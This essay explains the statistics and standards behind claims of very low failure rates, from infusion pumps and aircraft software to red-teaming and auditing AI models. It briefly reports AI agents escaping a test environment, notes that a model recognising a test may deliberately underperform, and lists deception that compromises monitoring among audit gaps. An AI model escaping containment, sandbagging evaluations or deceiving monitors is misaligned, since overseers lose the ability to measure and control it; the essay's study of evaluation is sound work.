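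A failure rate applies only to a particular pattern of use, so a rate measured in ordinary use doesn't cover adversaries. Suppose a certain sequence of button presses keeps the pump running when it should stop, and nurses enter that sequence by accident once in ten million sessions. For someone who knows the sequence and wants to cause harm, the pump fails every time. The 3/n rule doesn't cover this person, however many ordinary sessions the maker runs. Similarly, the AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were searching for a way out, so a long record of uneventful runs by other programs would have been weak evidence that the environment could contain them.

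### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known requirement for extreme reliability is that an airliner should have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight, though the aviation rules did not apply this figure to software faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that if a critical system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

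Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for a slightly different target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years. One failure is also too little data for a reliable verdict, so a proper test would take even longer.

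Testers can try to save time by fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward. Statisticians have built many reliability growth models for this purpose, and the models work quite well for modest targets. But the most frequent faults show up first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the total testing time after the 40th failure was 22 times the expected wait for the next one. After the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

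Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. For a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, the target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the model, programmers would reach this target after removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data and that every fix works.

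Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Moderate testing of each version would then support a claim of extreme reliability for the whole, but only if the versions fail independently. If each version fails on one input in a million, independence implies that two fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². However, people tend to make mistakes in the same hard places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

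Future versions might be less prone to failing together, but testing couldn't confirm it. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two of them would fail together about once in several billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, researchers who tested them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. The researchers might then conclude that the versions are independent, which would understate the risk several hundredfold. Butler and Finelli write that in experiments on joint failure at extreme levels of reliability, "negative results are possible, but never positive results."

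Systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a device handles one input a month and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, testing for the same target takes about 16 days. Flight computers don't qualify because they already handle ten or more inputs a second. The infusion pump doesn't qualify either, unless someone can simulate a session much faster than the fluid flows, and then the argument also assumes that the simulation is accurate.

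### Test miles for self-driving cars

Cars have a less extreme target. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to match this rate with confidence C. Their formula for driving without a single death is the pump calculation again, with R for the probability of getting through one mile safely:

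n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

At 95% confidence this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Even good cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars must drive if some deaths occur.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
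| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles when the difference is small. If the cars are only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock add that the death rate from human driving changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

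The waiting times depend on the size of the fleet. A message on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), questions the assumption of 100 cars and calculates that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about five months. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know whether a developer can demonstrate safety before selling the cars, and a fleet of 100,000 is more like a product the public is already using. Its software would also have to stay the same, or nearly so, for the miles to be counted together.

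### What prior belief adds

All these calculations use only the test results. An engineer usually knows more, such as how simple the design is and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. The test results then update these probabilities.

If the maker initially regards every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then after 1,000 clean sessions there is a 95% probability that the pump's rate is below 0.3%. The chance that the next 1,000 sessions will also be clean is only about 50%.

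Littlewood and Strigini give a general formula for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the prior. If a is 1, then b works like b hours of clean testing that took place before the test began. An observer with no prior knowledge might set a = 1 and b = 0, which gives an even chance of another t₀ hours. Such an observer would need a billion clean hours to expect, with even odds, a billion more.

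A strong prior shortens the test by supplying most of the required confidence in advance. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of a million hours without a failure, and the developer can test for only 1,000 hours. With a = 1, b has to be 999,000, so the developer must have thought the chance was almost even before the test started.

One possible source of such a conviction is the maker's record with a particular development method. If n earlier projects all met the standard and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one fails is therefore one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is too optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones and few makers have measured whether the old ones met the standard.

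People also disagree about how to represent ignorance. Setting a to ½ instead of 1, another common choice, gives even odds of a further 3t₀ hours without failure. Setting both a and b to 0 treats every order of magnitude of the failure rate as equally likely, but the formula then makes it certain that the software will never fail, however short the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept that total ignorance is hard to express. They reply that disagreements over the details can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude, which is convincing for any prior that doesn't assume the answer.

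Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the view that claims about software dependability can rarely be certain and will always depend partly on expert judgement. One cautious way to use an expert's judgement is to assume the worst about everything it leaves open. Say an expert is 99% sure that a pump fails in at most one session in a million. At worst, the remaining 1% is the chance that the pump fails every time, so the chance of failure in the next session could be as high as about 1%.

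After 1,000 trials without a failure, the worst plausible failure rate is around one in 1,000, since a much higher rate would almost certainly have produced a failure already. The chance of failure in the next session is then at most about five in a million. Neither the trials nor the expert's judgment could have supported that figure alone. The result depends on the expert's 99% figure, so someone who doubts the expert can reasonably reject it.

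### The evidential ceiling

Kaur avoids choosing a prior by asking only how far a result can shift someone's belief, wherever it starts. Take two hypotheses about an AI model: it has an elevated harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as ½. The likelihood ratio of a result is

Λ = P(result if the rate is elevated) / P(result if the rate is acceptable).

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the odds after the test. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest shift that any single result could produce within a fixed budget. There is one ceiling for results that count towards safety and another for results that count against it. For a fixed set of n prompts, the most reassuring result is no harmful outputs at all, with

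Λ₀ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, a clean result cuts the odds of a 1% harm rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. For 0.1% against 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so the odds barely change. No further analysis of the same results can raise the ceiling. The table shows how many clean trials Kaur's formula requires with r = ½.

| Elevated harm rate | Trials to cut the odds tenfold | Trials to cut the odds a hundredfold |
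|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that an AI model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold. If no one can run more than 100,000 trials, clean results alone can't provide that cut for harms that occur once in 100,000 trials.

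Skilled attackers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe AI models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to achieve the same reduction at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. An evaluator therefore learns little from a high attack success rate without also knowing how often the attacks succeed against acceptable models.

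Kaur warns against counting each probe in a campaign as a trial. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. To find out how good the campaign is, evaluators have to try it on an AI model they know is unsafe, and hardly any laboratories report doing so. Even this check can mislead, because an AI model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform.

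### Showing that a capability is absent

Evaluators often want to conclude that an AI model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a certain cyberattack. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat this as a test of the model's success rate. The evaluator chooses a threshold p₀, runs n independent trials, counts the k trials in which the model succeeds, and tests whether the results justify concluding that its true success rate is below p₀, so "absent" means "rarer than the threshold". When k is 0, an exact test of this kind reduces to the pump calculation, so a threshold of 1% needs about 300 trials.

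In a sequential version, the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops as soon as the ratio crosses one of two limits fixed in advance. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees.

Testing many capabilities further increases the number of trials needed for each. If an evaluator tests ten and each rate is right at its threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction, one of several that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted 5% error among the ten tests, so each needs about 530 clean trials instead of 300.

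Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published results and concluded that several widely cited evaluations ran too few trials for the thresholds that their policy claims imply. This means that the data were insufficient to show that the AI models lacked the capabilities, not that the models have them. The choice of threshold also deserves scrutiny, because even if a model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

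### Why a failure usually counts for more

A session of 101 ml refutes the claim that the pump never exceeds its limit, even if the tester picked the nastiest permitted case or ran a thousand near-identical sessions to find it. The failure only has to be real, to have happened within the stated conditions, and to involve something that the finished pump shares with the prototype. A success supports the claim only with the help of assumptions about sampling. (For the claim that a safe pump can be built, the positions are reversed: a failed prototype may just be a bad one.)

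A failure is usually stronger evidence than a success, even when the claim tolerates some failures. Suppose the pump fails either once in a million sessions, which is acceptable, or once in 1,000, which isn't. A thousand clean sessions shift the odds towards the acceptable rate by a factor of 2.7. If one of the thousand fails, the odds instead shift towards the unacceptable rate by a factor of about 370.

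Kaur's exception arises when harm is common and the two hypotheses are close together. With r = ½, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence. At twice that rate, a single failure favours neither hypothesis, and at higher rates it favours the safer one. For example, an AI model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate should produce two or three. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate, though seeing none favours it more strongly. The usual order is reversed only in a narrow band, from 0.13% to 0.27% in this case, where a failure still counts against the AI model but counts less than a clean result would in its favour.

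The exception also doesn't apply to whether an AI model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If a procedure falsely reports such an output only 1% of the time, one reproduced finding raises the odds that the model is capable of it by a factor of about 100. When the output is rare, a test that finds nothing barely changes those odds, because a capable model would probably have passed too.

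## How safety standards grade proofs, designs and tests

Measuring how often a flight computer fails could take a million years, so industries that need very low failure rates rely on standards that set out the work a developer has to do and the documents an assessor has to see. Most of these standards have levels, with higher levels requiring more work and evidence. But the levels measure different things in different schemes. Level 4 means a very low failure rate in one, a fairly thorough security inspection in another, and a component that works in the laboratory in a third.

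### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. It grades individual safety functions. The infusion pump's safety function is to stop the motor before the patient has received more than 100 ml. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which depends on how much it has to reduce the risk. The 2010 edition gives each level two target ranges:

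| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Some SIL 4 functions are much easier to test than others. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 failure-free trials give 95% confidence that a function fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. At one trial a minute, this would take three weeks. For a function in constant use, the same confidence that it fails no more than once in 10⁸ hours requires 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years of running.

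According to ABB, a maker of industrial control equipment, an engineer confirming that a function meets its level has to examine the predicted failure rate, the architecture and each device's "systematic capability", which concerns design mistakes. The predicted rate covers random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out component. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 instead lists techniques for preventing and finding software mistakes, and recommends them more strongly at higher levels.

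The standard recommends formal proof, one of these techniques, at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4, where a developer who omits it must give a reason. But the list has a single entry for formal proof, which doesn't distinguish proofs with well-tested premises from proofs whose premises are guesses. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 also highly recommends statistical testing for the final validation of SIL 4 software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

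Standards grade design features more exactly. Pilz's *IEC 62061* reproduces a grid from the corresponding standard for machinery. Under this grid, a single part can support a SIL 2 function if between 90% and 99% of its failures are either harmless or detected by the system itself. Two such parts, connected so that the function survives the loss of either, can support SIL 3. The second part protects against random failures, but not against a mistake that both parts share. For example, if both ran the pump program with the 16-bit counter, neither would stop the motor.

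A component's operating record can count as evidence of safety under the label "proven in use". Pepperl+Fuchs, another equipment maker, applies this label if a documented investigation has shown that the evidence from earlier applications is sufficient. The component must have a narrow, well-defined function, and its record must come from the same configuration, used under the same or very similar conditions. The maker must also have had a reliable way of learning about failures, because a clean record would be weak evidence if, for example, hospitals had replaced faulty pumps without reporting them.

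These conditions closely match the assumptions behind the 3/n rule. To support a rate of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, the record would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand pumps running continuously would take about four months to accumulate those hours.

### When a proof can replace a test in aircraft software

Aviation authorities normally accept DO-178C as the standard for airliner software. Its levels, A to E, depend on the worst effect that a software failure could have. A failure could be catastrophic at Level A, hazardous at Level B, major at Level C and minor at Level D, while Level E is for software that cannot affect safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E.

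DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any of its software levels. It gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", in a passage quoted by *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement. At Level B, they also have to make every decision come out both true and false, and at Level A they have to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the pump stops when the reading is at least 98 ml or the nurse presses a button, Level C requires one test of that decision, Level B two and Level A three, but none of these tests shows how often the program will fail.

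Under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, a developer who wanted credit for a proof had to persuade the certification authority that the method deserved it. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) includes a complaint from users that there were no objective criteria for judging such projects. DO-178C's formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets proofs replace certain kinds of testing. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation had already found formal verification a cost-effective alternative to testing. Two of the paper's five authors worked for those companies, so the assessment is not independent.

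To get credit under DO-333, the developer has to use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify that the method is sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The developer also has to describe and justify every assumption the proof rests on, such as the range of an input or the behaviour of the processor. A proof about the pump, for example, would need evidence that the sensor under-reads by at most 1 ml.

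A proof doesn't run the code, so it can't produce a coverage measurement, which helps testers find both gaps in their tests and code that no requirement calls for. Military Embedded Systems explains that developers who replace unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program) with proofs have to meet additional objectives, which they can do with a mix of formal verification and reviews. They have to show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or superfluous parts.

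DO-333 accepts a proof about source code in place of tests on the object code (the compiler's output) only if the developer shows that the compiler preserves the proved property. A developer can also analyse the compiled program directly. According to Moy and colleagues, Airbus does this to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most stack memory it can use. Both figures depend on the compiler, so a developer can't calculate them from source code alone. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, however much they have proved.

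The proof tools need justification too. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool, which means showing that developers can rely on its results. NASA reports that formal methods tools have rarely been qualified, and it paid for simulated qualifications of two tools between 2014 and 2016. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* describes another approach, in which the tool produces a proof certificate that an independent program checks.

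### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which grade how thoroughly an evaluator has examined a product. At EAL1, the evaluator tests the finished product against its documentation without help from the developer. At EAL4, the highest level that developers can probably afford for an existing product line, the evaluator also examines some of the source code. EAL6 adds a formal model of the security policy. EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested") adds a formal specification and a formal high-level design, and requires the developer to show formally that the descriptions correspond. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the seven levels and mainly revises terminology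 and corrects mistakes.

EAL7 requires formal descriptions only down to the high-level design. For the code, the developer has to provide a complete mapping to the design. seL4's proofs go further and cover the C code. EAL7 also requires more testing than EAL6. The evaluator repeats all of the developer's tests instead of a sample, but the product doesn't have to resist stronger attackers.

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria requires the formal model to cover all of a product's security functions. *Formal methods* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, acknowledges that this can be very hard for complex products, and allows developers to model only the most relevant parts while they move to the new edition. Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for CC:2022 transition* (2024) applies a similar rule to secure chips and to Java Card platforms, which run several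 applications on one smart card. These products account for almost all EAL6 and EAL7 certificates of the past 20 years. For a chip, the model must cover at least the functions that control access to memory and load new code, if the chip has them. The certificate states which functions the model covers, which a buyer can't tell from the overall level alone.

### The pump's limit under two schemes

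Infusion pumps have their own medical standards, but the 100 ml limit can illustrate how IEC 61508 and Common Criteria differ. Common Criteria applies to security, so for that standard the claim becomes that nobody without authorisation can make the pump deliver more than 100 ml.

| Subject | Documents for IEC 61508 at SIL 3 | Documents for Common Criteria at EAL7 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A hazard analysis that justifies SIL 3 | A list of threats, such as someone changing the 98 ml threshold over the hospital network |
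| Requirement | A specification of the stop function and its target failure rate | A formal model in which only authorised staff can change the threshold, with a proof that no sequence of commands gets round this |
| Sensor and motor | Failure-rate calculations and a justification of the architecture | A statement of the assumption that they work correctly |
| Software | A list of the techniques used, with reasons for any omissions, and verification reports | A formal specification and high-level design, and a mapping from the design to all the code |
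| Tests | Results for the software and for the complete pump | The developer's results, the evaluator's repetition of every test, and a report on attempted attacks |
| Changes | An analysis of how each change affects safety | Records that identify the exact version the evaluator examined |

If a batch of motors coasts for 3 seconds instead of 1, the worst case rises to 101 ml. A tester working to IEC 61508 might notice this in trials of the complete pump. A Common Criteria evaluator would take the motor's behaviour as given, and could correctly certify the controller even though the pump exceeds its limit.

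### Technology readiness levels

NASA introduced technology readiness levels in the 1980s to compare how mature different technologies are. At Level 1, the lowest, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. For Level 6, the National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* requires a test of a prototype or representative model in a relevant environment. Level 9 means the final product has worked in an actual mission, and the National Academies' *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008) gives documented mission results as the evidence.

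The scale does not specify a harm or a tolerable failure rate. One successful mission shows only that the technology can work. The Space Shuttle had completed 24 missions before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Even if those missions had been independent and alike, they would have supported only the claim that at most about 12% of missions fail.

### Do higher levels mean lower risk?

A developer who completes the activities prescribed for SIL 3 can call the result SIL 3 software, but this doesn't show that the software fails less than once in 10 million hours. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asks how much evidence there is that risk varies with the level, and questions the assumptions behind the standards. Researchers who searched the literature and ran a few small studies of their own found no evidence that any existing software standard improves products cost-effectively.

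Johnson's *Safety Integrity Levels* calls the reasoning behind software integrity levels circular. Nobody can measure the software's failure rate, so the developer follows a recommended process instead. But without a failure rate, it is hard to tell whether the process works. Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced the levels because its guidance treated software faults as unsuited to probabilities, yet IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels.

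McDermid sees advantages in evidence about the product itself. For the pump, this includes a proof that the program's counter can't wrap around, or measurements of how quickly the motor stops. A record that the programmers held the required reviews is evidence about the process. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers justify the safety of software mainly by appealing to the standards, with test results and other evidence in support. Developers could instead argue explicitly from the evidence to the safety claim, as in an assurance case.

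Following the process also doesn't make a system safe if its requirements are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The program did what its requirements specified, so further tests against those requirements would not have revealed the danger.

The main defence of process-based levels is that an assessor can audit activities even when nobody can measure the failure rate. For example, the assessor can check whether the tests covered every decision in the code and whether someone other than the programmer reviewed it. Fixed rules also make it harder for a developer to present only favourable evidence. Evidence about a product also depends partly on the process behind it, since a test report is of little use if nobody knows which version of the program the testers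 ran.

This is a good defence of the activities, but a weaker defence of the failure rates attached to them. DO-178C avoids the problem by not attaching failure rates. Product evidence has limits too. McDermid concludes that neither approach can readily show that software risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a common test in British safety law.

### Audit levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The levels grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

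| Level | Duration and access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; the auditor queries several versions of a system and sees a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled prompting reveals; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months; partial access to the system's internals, safety cases and staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
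| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all AI models and the authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

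Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if substantial investment began soon. They describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain.

From AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the AI model they examined is the one the company has deployed. Without that check, even excellent tests might have been run on the wrong system. The proposal mentions formal verification only at AAL-4, for the tools that keep tamper-evident records. A proof about those tools would make the records more trustworthy but wouldn't show that the AI model is safe.

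Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when a material change undermines the assumptions behind them, although there is no agreement yet on which changes should count. McDermid's question applies to this scale too, because it defines its levels by access, time and methods, and auditors have no experience yet with the two highest. But Brundage and colleagues state what each level is likely to miss, which helps keep readers from treating a completed audit as proof of safety.

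The schemes give the three classes of evidence very different amounts of credit:

| Scheme | What it grades | Conditional theorems | Architecture-dependent claims | Prototypes and working systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A safety function, by its target failure rate | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 | Credit for spare parts that take over and for detecting faults | "Proven in use" if the configuration and conditions match |
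| DO-178C with DO-333 | Software, by the worst effect of a failure | Can replace some tests if the developer justifies the method and its assumptions | Evidence has to apply to the compiled program and the aircraft's computer | Tests at Levels A to D; credit for service history needs the authority's agreement |
| Common Criteria | The thoroughness of a security evaluation | A formal model from EAL6; a formal specification and high-level design at EAL7 | The certificate covers the evaluated version; higher levels require a simple, layered design | Tests at every level, but no level requires a record of trouble-free use |
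| Technology readiness levels | The maturity of a technology | Analysis can support the early levels | No separate credit | The main evidence, up to success in a real mission at Level 9 |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | An auditor's confidence in conclusions about an AI developer | Only for record-keeping tools at AAL-4 | From AAL-2, a check that the tested and deployed AI models match | Tests of AI systems at every level |

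## How assurance cases weigh and combine evidence

An assurance case sets out the whole argument for a safety claim, so a reviewer can see how a theorem, a result about one controller and a prototype's record fit together. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a strict method for building such cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and have revised it several times since.

### A small case for the pump

An assurance case connects claims, such as "the motor stops within 1 second of the order", to evidence, such as a test report. An argument explains why a claim follows from the evidence, or from smaller claims called subclaims. A side claim states a condition that the argument depends on.

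*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a case meant to persuade a father that a student called Tim can safely drive his son to a football game. The evidence about Tim's driving might all be true, but no claim in the case covers the condition of Tim's car.

A case for the pump could look like this:

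| Claim | Support | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| No session delivers more than 100 ml | The theorem, together with the next four claims | The mathematical model fits the pump: the motor never restarts by itself, all the fluid passes the sensor, and the count begins at zero |
| The sensor under-reads by at most 1 ml | Measurements on a workbench | The measured sensors are like those in pumps on sale, including old ones |
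| The fluid never flows faster than 0.5 ml per second | Measurements with the thinnest fluid that the manual allows | No hospital uses a thinner fluid |
| The controller checks every second and orders a stop at 98 ml or more | A proof about firmware 2.3 on one 32-bit processor, and timing measurements | Pumps on sale have the same firmware, compiler settings and processor |
| The motor stops within 1 second of the order | Measurements of the delay | Pumps on sale have the same motor |

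The conditional theorem supports only the step from the four premises to the limit. Each root premise is a claim that needs its own support. The architecture-dependent result supports the claim about the controller, and its side claim lists what must not change.

The prototype's 1,000 sessions check the whole deduction at once, though they are not part of it. If the prototype had delivered 101 ml, a premise would have to be false or the model wrong, possibly in a way nobody had listed. The sessions also support a separate argument that the pump rarely exceeds its limit. That argument depends on the side claims that the trials resemble real use and that the product resembles the prototype.

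### Arguments without gaps

In many assurance cases, the subclaims strongly suggest the main claim but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive if possible, so that

side claim and all subclaims ⇒ main claim.

They argue that if the subclaims only suggest the conclusion, then either the step is a mistake or a subclaim is missing, and the gap could hide a safety flaw. Suppose the maker lists three hazards and shows that the pump controls each of them. This establishes that the pump is safe only if the list is complete and the maker has also considered the hazards in combination. The step therefore needs a side claim that both conditions hold, which the maker might support with a careful hazard analysis.

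This moves the uncertainty about whether a list is complete into a statement that a reviewer can examine. It doesn't remove the uncertainty, because no hazard analysis can prove completeness. While a case is unfinished, its authors can fill a gap with an unsupported side claim that something is missing, much as a Lean user marks an unfinished proof with "sorry".

Bloomfield and Rushby keep long mathematical proofs outside the assurance case. They use the finished proof as evidence in the case, along with claims about why its tools are trustworthy.

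Assurance cases also separate the claim about what was measured from the useful claim it supports. For a pump prototype, the measured claim might be that it passed 1,000 tests. Almost any pump will eventually pass 1,000 tests if nobody counts the failures, so the claim has to become "1,000 successive sessions stayed within the limit, and no other session failed". Inferring the useful claim, that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, requires side claims about the independence and conditions of the trials.

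*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the difference with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. The engines needed it, even though returning planes had only 1.11 bullet holes per square foot in the engines and 1.73 in the fuselage. The data came only from planes that had survived, and planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not come back.

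### Weighing the evidence

How strongly does a piece of evidence E support a claim C? The probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C | E), is not a good measure, because it may have been just as high before anyone looked at the evidence. Confirmation measures compare the probabilities before and after. One of them comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)].

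Suppose an expert puts the probability that the motor always stops in time at 50% before seeing the measurements and 90% afterwards. With base-10 logarithms, the measure is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm".

Another measure, from the codebreaker I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

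The expert's odds rose from 1 to 9, so Good's measure is log 9 = 0.95.

The two measures can rank evidence differently. If a second set of measurements raises the expert's confidence from 90% to 99%, Keynes's measure is 0.04, but Good's is 1.04, higher than for the first set. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge such disagreements but expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. This agreement seems doubtful for claims that people already believe. If confidence starts at 90%, Keynes's measure can't exceed 0.05 however good the evidence is, because a probability can't rise above 1. Good's measure is therefore more useful late in a safety case, when most claims already look likely.

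*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) includes a model of software testing that shows how misleading a high P(C | E) can be. The model's assumptions imply a 98.5% probability that the software is correct before the tests, and passing them raises it only to 99.5%. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the software is correct, and Good's measure is 0.47.

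The tests are weak because the model's test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, is unreliable. If the developers first make sure the specification is easy to test against, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time and Good's measure rises to 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby admit they made up the probabilities. They recommend such models for exploring which parts of an argument matter most.

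Evidence has no weight if it is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a test oracle worked well on the previous version of a system, but some requirements have changed. They give this evidence a weight of zero because it gives no information about how the oracle handles the new requirements. Zero may be slightly too low, since failure on the old version would have been a reason to doubt the oracle on the new one.

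A high score isn't enough reason to accept a claim. If someone draws a card and reports that it is an ace, the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4. Keynes's measure is log 13 = 1.11, far above the expert's 0.26, but the card is still probably not the ace of hearts. The report also gives no evidence that the card is red, which it must be if it is the ace of hearts. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require strong support for every part of a compound claim.

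The same ideas show which evidence to collect next. If E₁ is already in the case, adding E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

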